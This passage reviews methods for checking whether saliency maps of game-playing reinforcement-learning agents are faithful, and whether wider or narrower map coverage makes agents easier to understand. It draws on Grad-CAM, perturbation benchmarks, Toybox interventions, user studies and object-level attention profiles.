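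Draelos and Carin warn against judging a map by whether it highlights sensible objects. A classifier may recognise a train by the tracks, and a faithful map should then highlight the tracks. In their experiment, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly more with the objects than HiResCAM's did (31.8% against 29.1% for one network), although only HiResCAM's maps matched the network's calculations. Likewise, if a CoinRun agent does not use the coin, a faithful map should not highlight the coin.

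### Why the error differs between networks

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same normalised map at Impoola's last convolutional layer. Impoola averages each final feature map, so every cell in a map has the same gradient, whatever the later layers do with the averages. Averaging those gradients, as Grad-CAM does, therefore loses no information. At earlier layers the two methods can differ, because further convolutions come before the network's averaging.

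Impala flattens its feature maps instead, so the next layer has a separate weight for every cell. If one feature map responds equally to a saw in front of the character and a saw behind it, the network can learn to give the saw in front a large weight and the one behind a weight of zero. Grad-CAM applies the average weight to the whole feature map, which makes both saws equally bright and doubles the highlighted area. Comparing Impala and Impoola by Grad-CAM coverage would include an error that affects only Impala. Trumpp and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they compute gradients for the input pixels.

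HiResCAM is only a partial remedy for agents. The usual DQN and Impala networks have at least two fully connected layers after the flattening, and Draelos and Carin note that neither method has a guarantee in that case. For example, if the score is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and two cells have activations x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives the cells values of 2 and 1. But setting either cell to zero reduces the score to 0, so the output depends on both equally.

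It still makes sense to compute both the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM versions. HiResCAM uses the same gradients and activations, so it adds almost no computation, and a ranking that changes between the two is too fragile to report.

### Scrambling the network

If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to design two tests for image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the original. The other trains a second network on randomly assigned labels.

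Chaszczewicz (2023) reports in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that only two of the saliency methods fully passed. Several others still produced a convincing outline of a handwritten zero for a network that had trained on random labels and could only guess. Draelos and Carin report that Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps were among those that passed.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. Grad-CAM passed despite its averaging error, because the tests detect maps that ignore the weights, not maps that use them wrongly. Failure is also hard to interpret. Chaszczewicz cites Yona and Greenfeld's (2021) objection that a network's structure alone can produce sensible-looking maps for some combinations of method and task. A method that fails on one task may therefore still respond to the weights on another. The result can also depend on how researchers compare the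 maps, since some maps that looked nearly identical differed clearly on some numerical measures.

For coverage, it isn't enough for the test to show that the maps change, because two completely different maps can have the same coverage. A researcher should also compute the coverage of untrained agents, which Pandev could do easily because the first of the five checkpoints is at step 0. If the untrained Transformer-RND network already had higher coverage than the untrained DQN network, some of the final gap would come from the networks' design rather than from what the agents learned.

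Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the weight test to game-playing agents. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and computed maps for 1,000 frames per game with five perturbation methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square of the frame at a time, usually in black.
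- Noise Sensitivity, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs one small circle at a time.
- SARFA also perturbs small areas, but counts only effects specific to the chosen action.
- RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages them, weighted by the output.
- LIME divides the frame into patches, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

Most of the maps changed substantially when Huber and colleagues randomised the agent's weights. The clearest exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when only the output layer, which most directly determines the action, was randomised. The researchers traced this to the method's formula, which adds up the changes in all the action scores. When they measured only the chosen action's score, the maps became far more dependent on the output layer. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made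 hardly any difference.

### Uncovering a frame piece by piece

The same benchmark includes a more direct test of faithfulness, called insertion. It starts with every pixel in a frame hidden and uncovers 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with the highest saliency. After each step, the researcher records the agent's output for the action it chose on the full frame. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output recovers quickly and the area under the curve is large.

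Huber and colleagues ran four versions. They hid pixels either in black or in random colours, and they measured either the Q-value or the advantage, the part of the Q-value that is specific to the chosen action. These are some of the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, with randomly generated maps as a baseline:

| Measured output and filling | Occlusion Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
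| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, random colours | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random colours | −0.52 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity does about six times as well as random maps on the Q-value with black filling, but worse than random maps with random colours. The test with black filling is biased towards it because the method itself works by painting squares black. When Huber and colleagues switched the squares to grey, its score with random colours rose to 2.98, but its score with black filling fell to roughly that of random maps. They had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find ones that worked everywhere, and still no method did well in all four versions of the test. In the original comparison, random maps beat every method on the advantage with random colours in Frostbite and Space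 Invaders.

The choice of output also mattered. With black filling, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME was best for both the advantage and the Q-value. Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME narrowly beat it in Space Invaders. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. That makes sense, because a high score suggests the game is going well but is little help in choosing between left and right. Whether the score display counts towards an agent's coverage can therefore depend on the saliency method.

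Even a high insertion score wouldn't validate a coverage figure, because insertion uses only the order of the pixels. For example, squaring every value in map A from the earlier sections turns 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 into 1.0, 0.36 and 0.01. The pixel order and insertion score stay the same, but coverage at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 25% to 6.25%.

### How reliable are faithfulness scores?

The dependence on the filling also occurs outside Atari agents. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the scores themselves, using 10,000 test images and one classifier for small photographs. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector, which traces outlines in the photograph and ignores the network. A reliable faithfulness score should consistently rank the edge detector last.

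The ranking of saliency methods depended on how the pixels were removed. One test removed the most salient pixels first and tracked the drop in the classifier's confidence, and the best method differed between average-coloured and randomly coloured filling. Another removed the least salient pixels first, which should leave the confidence high if the map is good. The ranking then reversed, and the edge detector was among the best methods. One reason is that an edge detector gives low saliency to large areas of plain colour, and painting over those removes little information.

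The scores also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently the methods ranked across images. Alpha is 1 if the order is the same for every image and 0 if the orders are random. The highest value they found was 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. They also compared two scores that are both supposed to measure faithfulness. One is calculated by removing the most salient pixels first, and the other by removing single pixels and correlating the effect with their saliency. The rank correlations between the two scores were only 0 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method.

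They present these results as an illustration from a single network, and Grad-CAM wasn't among the methods. But Huber and colleagues found similar instability in four games, so the problem probably isn't limited to that network. A likely cause is that a picture full of holes or coloured dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar and not because it lacks something the network needs.

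### Showing the agent only the highlighted part

A test better suited to coverage keeps the highlighted part of the frame, hides the rest and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. Zuo, Khan and colleagues used this test in six environments in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), and they call it accuracy. Their method, VisionMask, trains a separate network to produce a mask for each action. The training favours small masks that lead the agent to its original action and leave out nothing informative.

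Here are the shares of frames, in per cent, in which the agent kept its action in three of the environments:

| Method | Super Mario Bros | Ms. Pac-Man | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | 16.9 | 46.1 | 92.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 42.4 | 97.6 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 92.6 | 82.5 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 98.1 |

The maps from Noise Sensitivity and SARFA preserve nearly everything the agent needs in the highway environment but very little in Super Mario Bros. A saliency method that works in one game therefore may not work in another, and Grad-CAM, which this comparison doesn't include, would need its own test in CoinRun.

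Three problems weaken the high scores as evidence. VisionMask is trained on almost the same objective that the test measures. RISE produces nearly uniform maps, so the agent still receives most of the frame, and a map that highlights everything would score 100%. An agent that runs to the right on almost any frame would pass with almost any mask. The natural control is a random patch of the same size. If the agent chooses the same action just as often with the random patch, the highlighted pixels have no special importance.

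In a side experiment in Super Mario Bros., Zuo and colleagues varied the permitted area of the mask from 10% of the frame to 20% and 40%. The masks became much less concentrated, with the sparseness index falling from 79.0 to 58.6 and 48.1, but accuracy was 95.9%, 94.5% and 95.8%. The scores for insertion and for deletion, which removes the most salient pixels first, barely changed. This is the most awkward result for coverage, because the same agent can have narrow or wide maps that do equally well on these tests, so we can't use the tests to determine which width is right. The permitted area varied by 30 percentage points, about three times the gap between the top and bottom agents in Pandev's table. Grad-CAM has no such setting, but the choice of layer and threshold has a similar effect on the area.

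### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Hiding pixels produces frames that could never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game itself, using Toybox, a set of Atari-style games in which a researcher can move any object or change the displayed score. Their survey of 46 claims had found only three with further experimental evidence, so they tested three explanations of their own. They used agents trained with A2C and made gradient maps, blurring maps and object maps, which are made by hiding one whole object at a time. They didn't test Grad-CAM.

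In Breakout, the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. When it has opened a tunnel through the wall, the tunnel often lights up in the saliency map, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the saliency weakened after a shift to the left and grew stronger after a shift to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. This refutes the general explanation, though the map could still be correct, because the agent may treat tunnels on the two sides differently.

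In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The agent may have used the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and did worst when the score changed erratically. Yet the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play.

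For the object maps, the four correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. All but one are described as insignificant in the paper's text, but three have p-values below 0.001 in the appendix table. The relationship is therefore probably real but weak, since even the largest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

Here, the maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score display, but not how it used the display or that a different number there could ruin its play. Coverage is even less informative, because it would count the display as a few dozen bright pixels whether or not changing the number ruined the agent's play.

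The last explanation was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. The blurring maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the relationship disappeared for four of them and was slight for the fifth. The original correlations may have come from something else that varies during normal play, such as the enemies' position in the maze.

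### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps "an exploratory tool", useful for forming a hypothesis that an experiment can then test. They suggest stating in advance which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

Two of the three tested claims in their survey show how well such tests can work. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their visualisations that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders, their agent strongly preferred to shoot from the far left, which suited the enemy ships' triangular formation. When they inverted the formation, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships.

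This is a good defence of the maps, because an unfaithful map does little more than waste an experiment. The defence doesn't apply to coverage. A researcher who sees a bright coin on a map can move the coin to see whether the agent follows it, but a coverage of 28.1% doesn't show the researcher what to change. And if a study ranks agents by coverage without an experiment to check the maps, any error in the maps directly affects the ranking.

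## Is an agent with wider or narrower attention easier to understand?

Even if saliency maps were perfectly faithful and their coverage figures stable, a researcher would still have to decide whether high or low coverage makes an agent easier to understand. Pandev counts high coverage as good, while Trumpp and colleagues link low coverage to better play. There is a reasonable argument for each answer, but there are counterexamples to both. User studies haven't resolved the question, mainly because none found so far compares agents with wide maps to agents with narrow ones.

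### The argument for narrow maps

A narrow saliency map gives a person less to think about. Someone who wants to know why a CoinRun agent jumped has to consider every highlighted object, and possibly combinations of them. With two objects there are three possibilities, since the jump could depend on the first, the second or both. With six objects there are 63. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) gives much the same reason for preferring explanations that use few features, which is that people can't process a lot of information at once.

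But a narrow map may highlight something the agent shouldn't rely on. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents to do this. They added "hint pixels" encoding an expert agent's most likely move to the top of each Atari frame, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. A control group got random hints. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In the saliency maps, however, the agents with real hints mostly attended to the hint pixels, while the control agents in Breakout tracked the paddle, ball and bricks.

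Whether this example counts against narrow maps depends on what we mean by "understand". The hint-copying agent is very simple, and anyone who can read the hints should be able to predict most of its moves. But it isn't trustworthy, because it would probably fail without the hints. The example therefore refutes the idea that narrow attention is good, but not the idea that it is easy to follow.

A Pong agent from the same study is a better counterexample. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle, ignoring even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent could rely on a precise series of actions. The saliency map is easy to read, but a viewer can't predict from it where the paddle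 will go next without knowing that series of actions, which isn't visible in the frame.

### The argument for wide maps

A wide saliency map may show that the agent attends to more of what matters. If a frame contains two saws, an enemy and a chasm, and the map highlights all four, a viewer can expect the agent to avoid all four. If it highlights only one saw, the viewer has to guess what the agent will do at the other three hazards. People may also predict what an agent will do by asking what they would do in its place, which works best if the agent responds to the same things they do.

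The crowded frame also weakens the argument for narrow maps. Four hazards can be combined in 15 ways, but a single rule, "keep away from anything dangerous", covers them all. A person has to remember the rules an agent follows, and there needn't be more rules when more pixels are highlighted.

If people understand an agent by putting themselves in its place, an agent whose attention resembles a person's should be easier to understand, and that attention isn't necessarily wide. When Krauss and Yairi compared human players with agents, the masks for human play were sparser.

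Wide maps can also mean that an agent hasn't learned what to look for. Greydanus and colleagues followed a Breakout agent through training and found that its saliency was unfocused at first, while its policy map later focused on the ball and paddle. A rule that always favored wide maps would therefore rank the agent higher when it had barely started to learn.

Both kinds of map can therefore belong to agents that are easy or hard to follow:

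| | Easy to follow | Hard to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow map | copies an expert's move from the hint pixels | plays a memorised series of moves while attending to its own paddle |
| Wide map | avoids every hazard in a crowded frame | has barely trained and responds to a bit of everything |

Greydanus and colleagues describe where the saliency falls but don't measure its area, and the agent in the crowded frame is hypothetical. The table shows that width alone doesn't determine how easy an agent is to understand, but it doesn't show how often each case occurs. Coverage could still be a useful rough guide if most agents with narrow maps are easy to follow, which someone would have to check.

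### Scores for simple explanations

Researchers who evaluate explanations have mostly preferred narrow maps. Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as −Σ P ln P, where P is each feature's share of the total absolute importance, and they consider lower complexity better. For a saliency map without negative values, this complexity is the same entropy that measures attention spread.

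Zuo and colleagues score their VisionMask maps by sparseness instead. They use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. In its usual form, with the N cells sorted from the faintest, v₁, to the brightest, v_N,

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (vₖ / Σⱼ vⱼ) · (N − k + 0.5)/N.

G is 0 if all cells are equally bright and close to 1 if one cell has all the saliency. For the two 4×4 maps used as examples earlier, the scores are:

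| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (lower is simpler) | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Sparseness (higher is simpler) | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Both scores favour map B. They are closely related to coverage. Suppose a map of N cells has a share c of its cells equally bright and the rest dark. Its coverage is c, its complexity is ln(cN) and its sparseness is 1 − c. On such maps, lower coverage always gives a better score, and the two scores add no information beyond coverage. If Pandev's maps looked like this, both scores would put DQN first and ICM last, the reverse of the order in Pandev's table.

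Zuo and colleagues write that higher sparseness means "more understandable explanations", citing a 2020 paper by Chalasani and colleagues. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) is more cautious about the entropy version, which it says is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. For example, a viewer would probably find one bright block over a saw easier to describe than the same number of bright cells scattered over the sky, but entropy does not measure this difference.

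### From simple explanations to simple agents

Bhatt and colleagues intend these scores for someone who has one trained model and is choosing between several methods for explaining it. Averaging two explanations can raise the complexity score without making the model any harder to understand. In their example, one method explains a prediction from two features with the values (−1, 0), and another with (0, 1). Each explanation uses a single feature, so both have a complexity of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of ln 2, the maximum for two features.

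The results from Zuo and colleagues show the same thing on a larger scale. For one trained Super Mario Bros agent, sparseness ranges from 2.0% with RISE to 98.3% with LIME. If sparseness measured interpretability, the same agent would be rated almost fully interpretable with one method and almost uninterpretable with the other.

One might reply that a fair comparison would use one method for all agents. That removes the most obvious problem, but the order of the agents can still depend on which method it is. Here is the sparseness, in per cent, of the maps for the six agents that Zuo and colleagues tested:

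| Agent's game | LIME | Noise Sensitivity | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 98.3 | 63.3 | 82.3 |
| Seaquest | 97.7 | 75.1 | 97.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 96.6 | 57.4 | 89.5 |
| VizDoom | 96.4 | 62.1 | 47.8 |
| Enduro | 90.2 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Highway driving | 80.5 | 83.8 | 84.8 |

The highway agent has the least sparse maps according to LIME and the sparsest according to Noise Sensitivity. The two methods order 11 of the 15 pairs of agents differently. The agents play different games, so there is little reason to rank them, and methods might agree better about several agents in one game. LIME's maps are also binary masks made of large patches, which partly explains why its scores are so high. Still, the table gives reason not to assume that a ranking from one method would hold under another.

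Ranking agents by these scores assumes that if a method gives a simpler map for agent A than for agent B, A is easier to understand. That assumption could be false if the method is less faithful for A, as Grad-CAM can be for networks that flatten their feature maps. A map that highlights one arbitrary pixel gets perfect simplicity scores but explains nothing, which is a good reason to require faithfulness too, as Bhatt and colleagues do. The assumption could also be false if the map is faithful but leaves out the complicated part, such as how the Amidar agent used the score display.

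*What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes an alternative, effective complexity, which avoids the arbitrary-pixel problem. Nguyen and Martínez (2020) define it as the smallest number of important features that keeps the model's expected loss within a set tolerance. Because the definition refers to the model's performance, it is a more sensible starting point for comparing agents. But using it this way still means assuming that an agent is easier to understand if it needs fewer features, and the Pong agent is a reason to doubt that.

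### Narrow maps in ambiguous cases

In the CT scans that Octadion and colleagues studied, the classifier's Grad-CAM map tended to be more concentrated when their system listed more organs for the scan (rank correlation −0.303). If narrow maps were a sign of simple decisions, we would expect them on scans with fewer organs listed, where the network's choice should be easier.

A plausible explanation is that easy scans contain evidence throughout the image, while hard ones have to be judged from a few details. Similarly, on an open stretch in CoinRun, almost any part of the scene may be evidence for running right, but near a chasm the decision could depend on the few pixels that show how far away the edge is. An agent that often faces close decisions would then have narrow maps without being easy to predict.

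The correlation is clearly not due to chance, but it is weak. Its square is 0.09, so the number of organs listed accounts for about 9% of the variation in the entropy ranks. Some example maps also fit the pattern poorly. The classifier often mistakes the right kidney or the spleen for the left kidney, and Octadion and colleagues show maps in which the saliency extends into those neighbouring organs, which presumably makes the maps wider. Some of the ambiguity may come from the original images' low resolution of 28×28 pixels. More importantly, the study compares different images for one network and measures the network's confidence. It doesn't compare networks or ask people what they understood. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that narrow means simple, but it isn't evidence that wide maps are better.

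### Readable features in CoinRun

Saliency maps don't measure whether people can make sense of the features inside a network. In 2020, researchers tested this with CoinRun agents trained by PPO. They began with an agent trained for about 2 billion steps on randomly generated levels, and mathematically grouped the channels of one convolutional layer into a small number of features. For each feature, they collected patches of the screen that activated it strongly, and found that some features responded to coins, saws or enemies moving left.

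They then trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features per agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently focused on the same objects and if its effect on the value output made sense. For example, a feature for background objects should have no effect. Averaged over the two agents and two raters, the results were:

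| Training levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest of the four ratings | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4% and 53% | 63.0% |
| 300 | 13% | 6% and 23% | 67.3% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10% and 21% | 74.2% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24% and 45% | 90.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54% and 90% | 97.5% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75% and 90% | 98.8% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70% and 96% | 99.3% |

Agents trained on more levels had more readable features and did better on levels they hadn't seen. All 14 agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so it would have been almost impossible to tell from training scores which ones would do poorly on new levels. The agents trained on few levels had apparently memorised them. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly throughout a level, as if the network were counting the steps to the end, and the features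 behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

To explain this, the team proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training situations are varied enough. An agent trained on a few levels can rely on memorised details, but an agent trained on many levels needs features that work across them, such as a detector for saws. The team called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

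The ratings are quite noisy. The two raters' scores for the same agent differed by 17 percentage points on average. For one of the agents with 100 levels, one rater gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. Without that higher rating, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, so the apparent dip between 100 and 1,000 levels is probably noise. The researchers also note that the raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value graph was, and that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which may have biased the results. They describe the results as mainly illustrative. Still, the rise from below 20% to above 80% is much larger than the typical disagreement between the raters.

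All these ratings concern the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because the team had much more difficulty finding readable features in the others. The third layer's features correspond to the objects that CoinRun rearranges from level to level. Features in the earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns, and those in the later layers were hard-to-decipher mixtures of objects. An agent's readability can therefore depend on which layer is examined.

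Pandev's agents trained on 10 levels, a tenth of the smallest number in this experiment. If the trend holds, few of their features would be readable, and the coverage table might be ranking five agents whose internals are all hard to understand. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it didn't test 10 levels, DQN or curiosity bonuses, and its networks may differ from Pandev's. Pandev's agents also trained for only 1 million steps, so some may not have had time to memorise even 10 levels. Still, the result is a clear reason to vary the number of training levels before attributing a difference in interpretability to curiosity.

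The team didn't measure coverage, so the experiment can't show whether agents with readable features have wide maps. In an example frame from the well-trained agent, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total effect on the value output, which suggests a narrow map. The researchers then blurred the highlights so that stronger effects would take up more space on the screen. A larger highlight in the finished maps can therefore mean a stronger effect rather than a larger relevant area.

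### What people learn from agents' maps

User studies have tested whether saliency maps help people at all, which is a simpler question than whether narrow or wide ones help more. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of the control agent and the hint-copying agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students had to say which agent had the more robust strategy:

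| | Control agent (correct) | Hint-copying agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, but every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing alone could account for part of the improvement. The comments suggest that the maps also mattered, since students who changed their minds generally wrote that the other agent was watching "the green dots". They were responding to where that agent looked. If the same small area had been highlighted over the ball, they might well have preferred the agent with the narrow map.

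Huber, Weitz and colleagues, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, report a more careful experiment, first published in 2021. They trained three DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One learned from the normal game score, one got rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, played the game themselves and passed a quiz on its rules. They then watched short video summaries of the agents, in one of four versions:

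| | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Situations chosen at random from the agent's play | 33 people | 34 people |
| Important and varied situations | 33 people | 33 people |

A situation counted as important if the agent's Q-values differed greatly between actions, which meant the choice of action mattered. Each summary contained five situations, with the ten steps before and after each one.

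The participants had two main tasks. In the first, they described each agent's strategy in their own words and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. Two of the researchers had written the correct answers in advance, and anyone who chose more than three objects scored zero. In the second, they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, and the researchers compared these choices with the agents' scores. Participants also rated how satisfied they were with the explanations.

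People who saw important situations were significantly better at picking the objects than those who saw random ones. Among people who saw no saliency maps, those shown important situations were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any of the results, though there were trends toward slightly better written descriptions with important situations and slightly better choices between agents with random ones.

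A comparison of two groups of about 33 people each would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, around 0.7 standard deviations, so the maps may have helped a little without the study detecting it. But most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers, and some disliked them. One wrote that they didn't know whether to prefer an AI that looked around more of the board or one that focused on a small area, even though they had just completed a tutorial and a quiz on saliency maps.

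Huber and colleagues chose a saliency method that highlights less of the frame, and they let people pause the videos, because moving highlights are hard to follow. They concluded that these measures weren't enough. This is mild evidence that narrowing maps isn't enough to make them useful, although the study had no group with wider maps for comparison.

Other studies have compared saliency maps with different explanations or not used them at all. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people could match maps of highlighted objects to the right scenes from Pac-Man. Saulières describes a 2020 study that compared object maps with reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward into its sources. People understood the agent better when they saw the decomposition, but it may have overloaded some of them. More information can both help and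 overwhelm people, so we can't assume that either wider or narrower attention is easier to understand.

Three studies from 2023 turned to other explanations:

- Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, altered Pac-Man frames just enough to make the agent choose another action. They report that their altered frames helped people analyse the agents' strategies better than those from an earlier method.
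- *RACCER* (2023) also used altered situations. Participants saw ten examples of an agent's behaviour and then predicted its actions in new ones, and counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning improved their predictions.
- *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) showed people what would have happened after a different action and asked which of two kinds of reward the agent preferred. Its two experiments included 115 and 49 people.

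In 2025, Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine game situations with VisionMask maps and reported that over 89% found the maps helpful. In their appendix, they describe the question as whether the map's explanation matched the participant's own understanding and seemed reasonable. A yes could therefore mean that the map highlighted what the participant expected, even if the agent relied on something else. Participants didn't have to predict anything, and they saw only one kind of map, so the result doesn't show whether VisionMask's sparseness affected their answers.

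### Has anyone tested width itself?

Two searches of preprints for user studies of agents' saliency maps found 12 papers, and none appears to correlate coverage or attention spread with how well people understand agents. Neither search included the words "coverage" or "spread", and both could have missed studies published elsewhere. As far as these searches show, no one has tested whether wider or narrower attention makes an agent easier to understand.

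Reanalysing the existing experiments to answer this question would be difficult because they include so few agents. Each agent has one average coverage and one average score for how well people understood it, so it counts as a single data point, however many people took part. Huber and colleagues' experiment had 133 participants but only three agents, which gives three data points. With three agents, a correlation would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant, and with Pandev's five it would have to reach about 0.88. With 30 agents, 0.36 would be enough. Saliency studies have rarely included close to 30 agents, since they typically explain a single agent on a few frames, as Beylier and colleagues observe.

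A smaller experiment could test the argument about human memory on its own. Three groups of people could watch the same Super Mario Bros agent, each with maps made under a different VisionMask area limit (10%, 20% or 40%), and predict its next moves, as in *RACCER*. The three limits preserve the agent's actions about equally well. If the group with the narrowest maps predicted best, narrow maps would be easier to use, at least for that agent. Showing that agents with narrow maps are themselves easier to understand would still require testing many agents.

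## Which other measures could support a comparison of agents?

Recording which objects the saliency falls on would improve on coverage. Researchers can also change the game or the network and observe how the agent's play changes, or leave saliency out and measure how simple or predictable the agent's behaviour is. These methods measure different things, so the right choice depends on how a study defines interpretability.

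### Saliency per object

Beylier and colleagues describe each agent by an attention profile, which lists how much of its saliency falls on each object in the game. They compute it by relevance propagation in two passes. The first pass runs from the output back to the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keeps the smallest set of units that holds at least 90% of the relevance. The second runs from each of those units back to the pixels and adds up the relevance within each object. The profile value of object o is

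h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · rₖ(o, x),

where X is the set of labelled inputs, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k for the output, and rₖ(o, x) is the part of unit k's relevance that falls on the object.

Suppose only two units matter in a Breakout frame. The first carries 70% of the relevance, of which 80% comes from the ball and 20% from the bricks. The second carries the other 30%, of which 10% comes from the ball and 90% from the bricks. The ball's value is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, and the bricks' value is 0.41.

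The measure needs labelled frames. Beylier and colleagues used a fixed set of 50 inputs per game, each a stack of four consecutive frames. Every object had to be present, and no two could overlap. The researchers read the positions of moving objects from the game's memory, so nobody had to draw outlines by hand.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. To check that such differences exceed the variation between seeds, the team used a statistic that is 0 if agents from the same algorithm are no more alike than agents from different ones, and 1 if the groups separate completely. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four Atari games. (The p-value was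 0.01 each time, the lowest possible with the 99 random shuffles they used.)

### Do the profiles predict behaviour?

If DQN agents rely on the bricks, changing the bricks' colour should reduce their reward more than it reduces PPO agents' reward. Beylier and colleagues tested this on all 40 Breakout agents and measured the relative change in reward, which is 0 if the agent plays as well as before and −1 if it scores nothing. The change approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN during training and stayed around 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together have about as many pixels as the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any algorithm.

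This is much better evidence than a saliency map alone, although it supports only a rough prediction. A2C and PPO agents had about a fifth of their attention on the bricks but lost almost no performance when the colour changed, so a 20% share doesn't mean that an agent needs the bricks' usual colour. The four algorithms also fall into two pairs, A2C with PPO and DQN with QR-DQN, so it is hard to tell whether attention or something else about the DQN family caused the failures. The replay-buffer experiment provides some evidence that attention mattered, because DQN agents with smaller buffers paid less attention to the bricks and also performed better with the new colour, though the link was weaker for QR-DQN.

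A second test used three versions of Pong. The first has a single ball. The second adds an extra ball that earns nothing, and in the third the agent gains a point for hitting the extra ball and loses one for missing it. Agents attended mostly to the original ball when the extra ball earned nothing, and mostly to the extra ball when both balls earned points. The profiles of 50 agents from each of the two-ball versions separated almost completely, with a score of 0.97 on the same statistic.

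Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often chose the ball that had received more attention. Those trained with the worthless ball sometimes chose it, which matches the attention it still received. The team plots the choice frequencies without printing the values, so the test mainly shows that the profile predicts which ball an agent prefers rather than how strongly.

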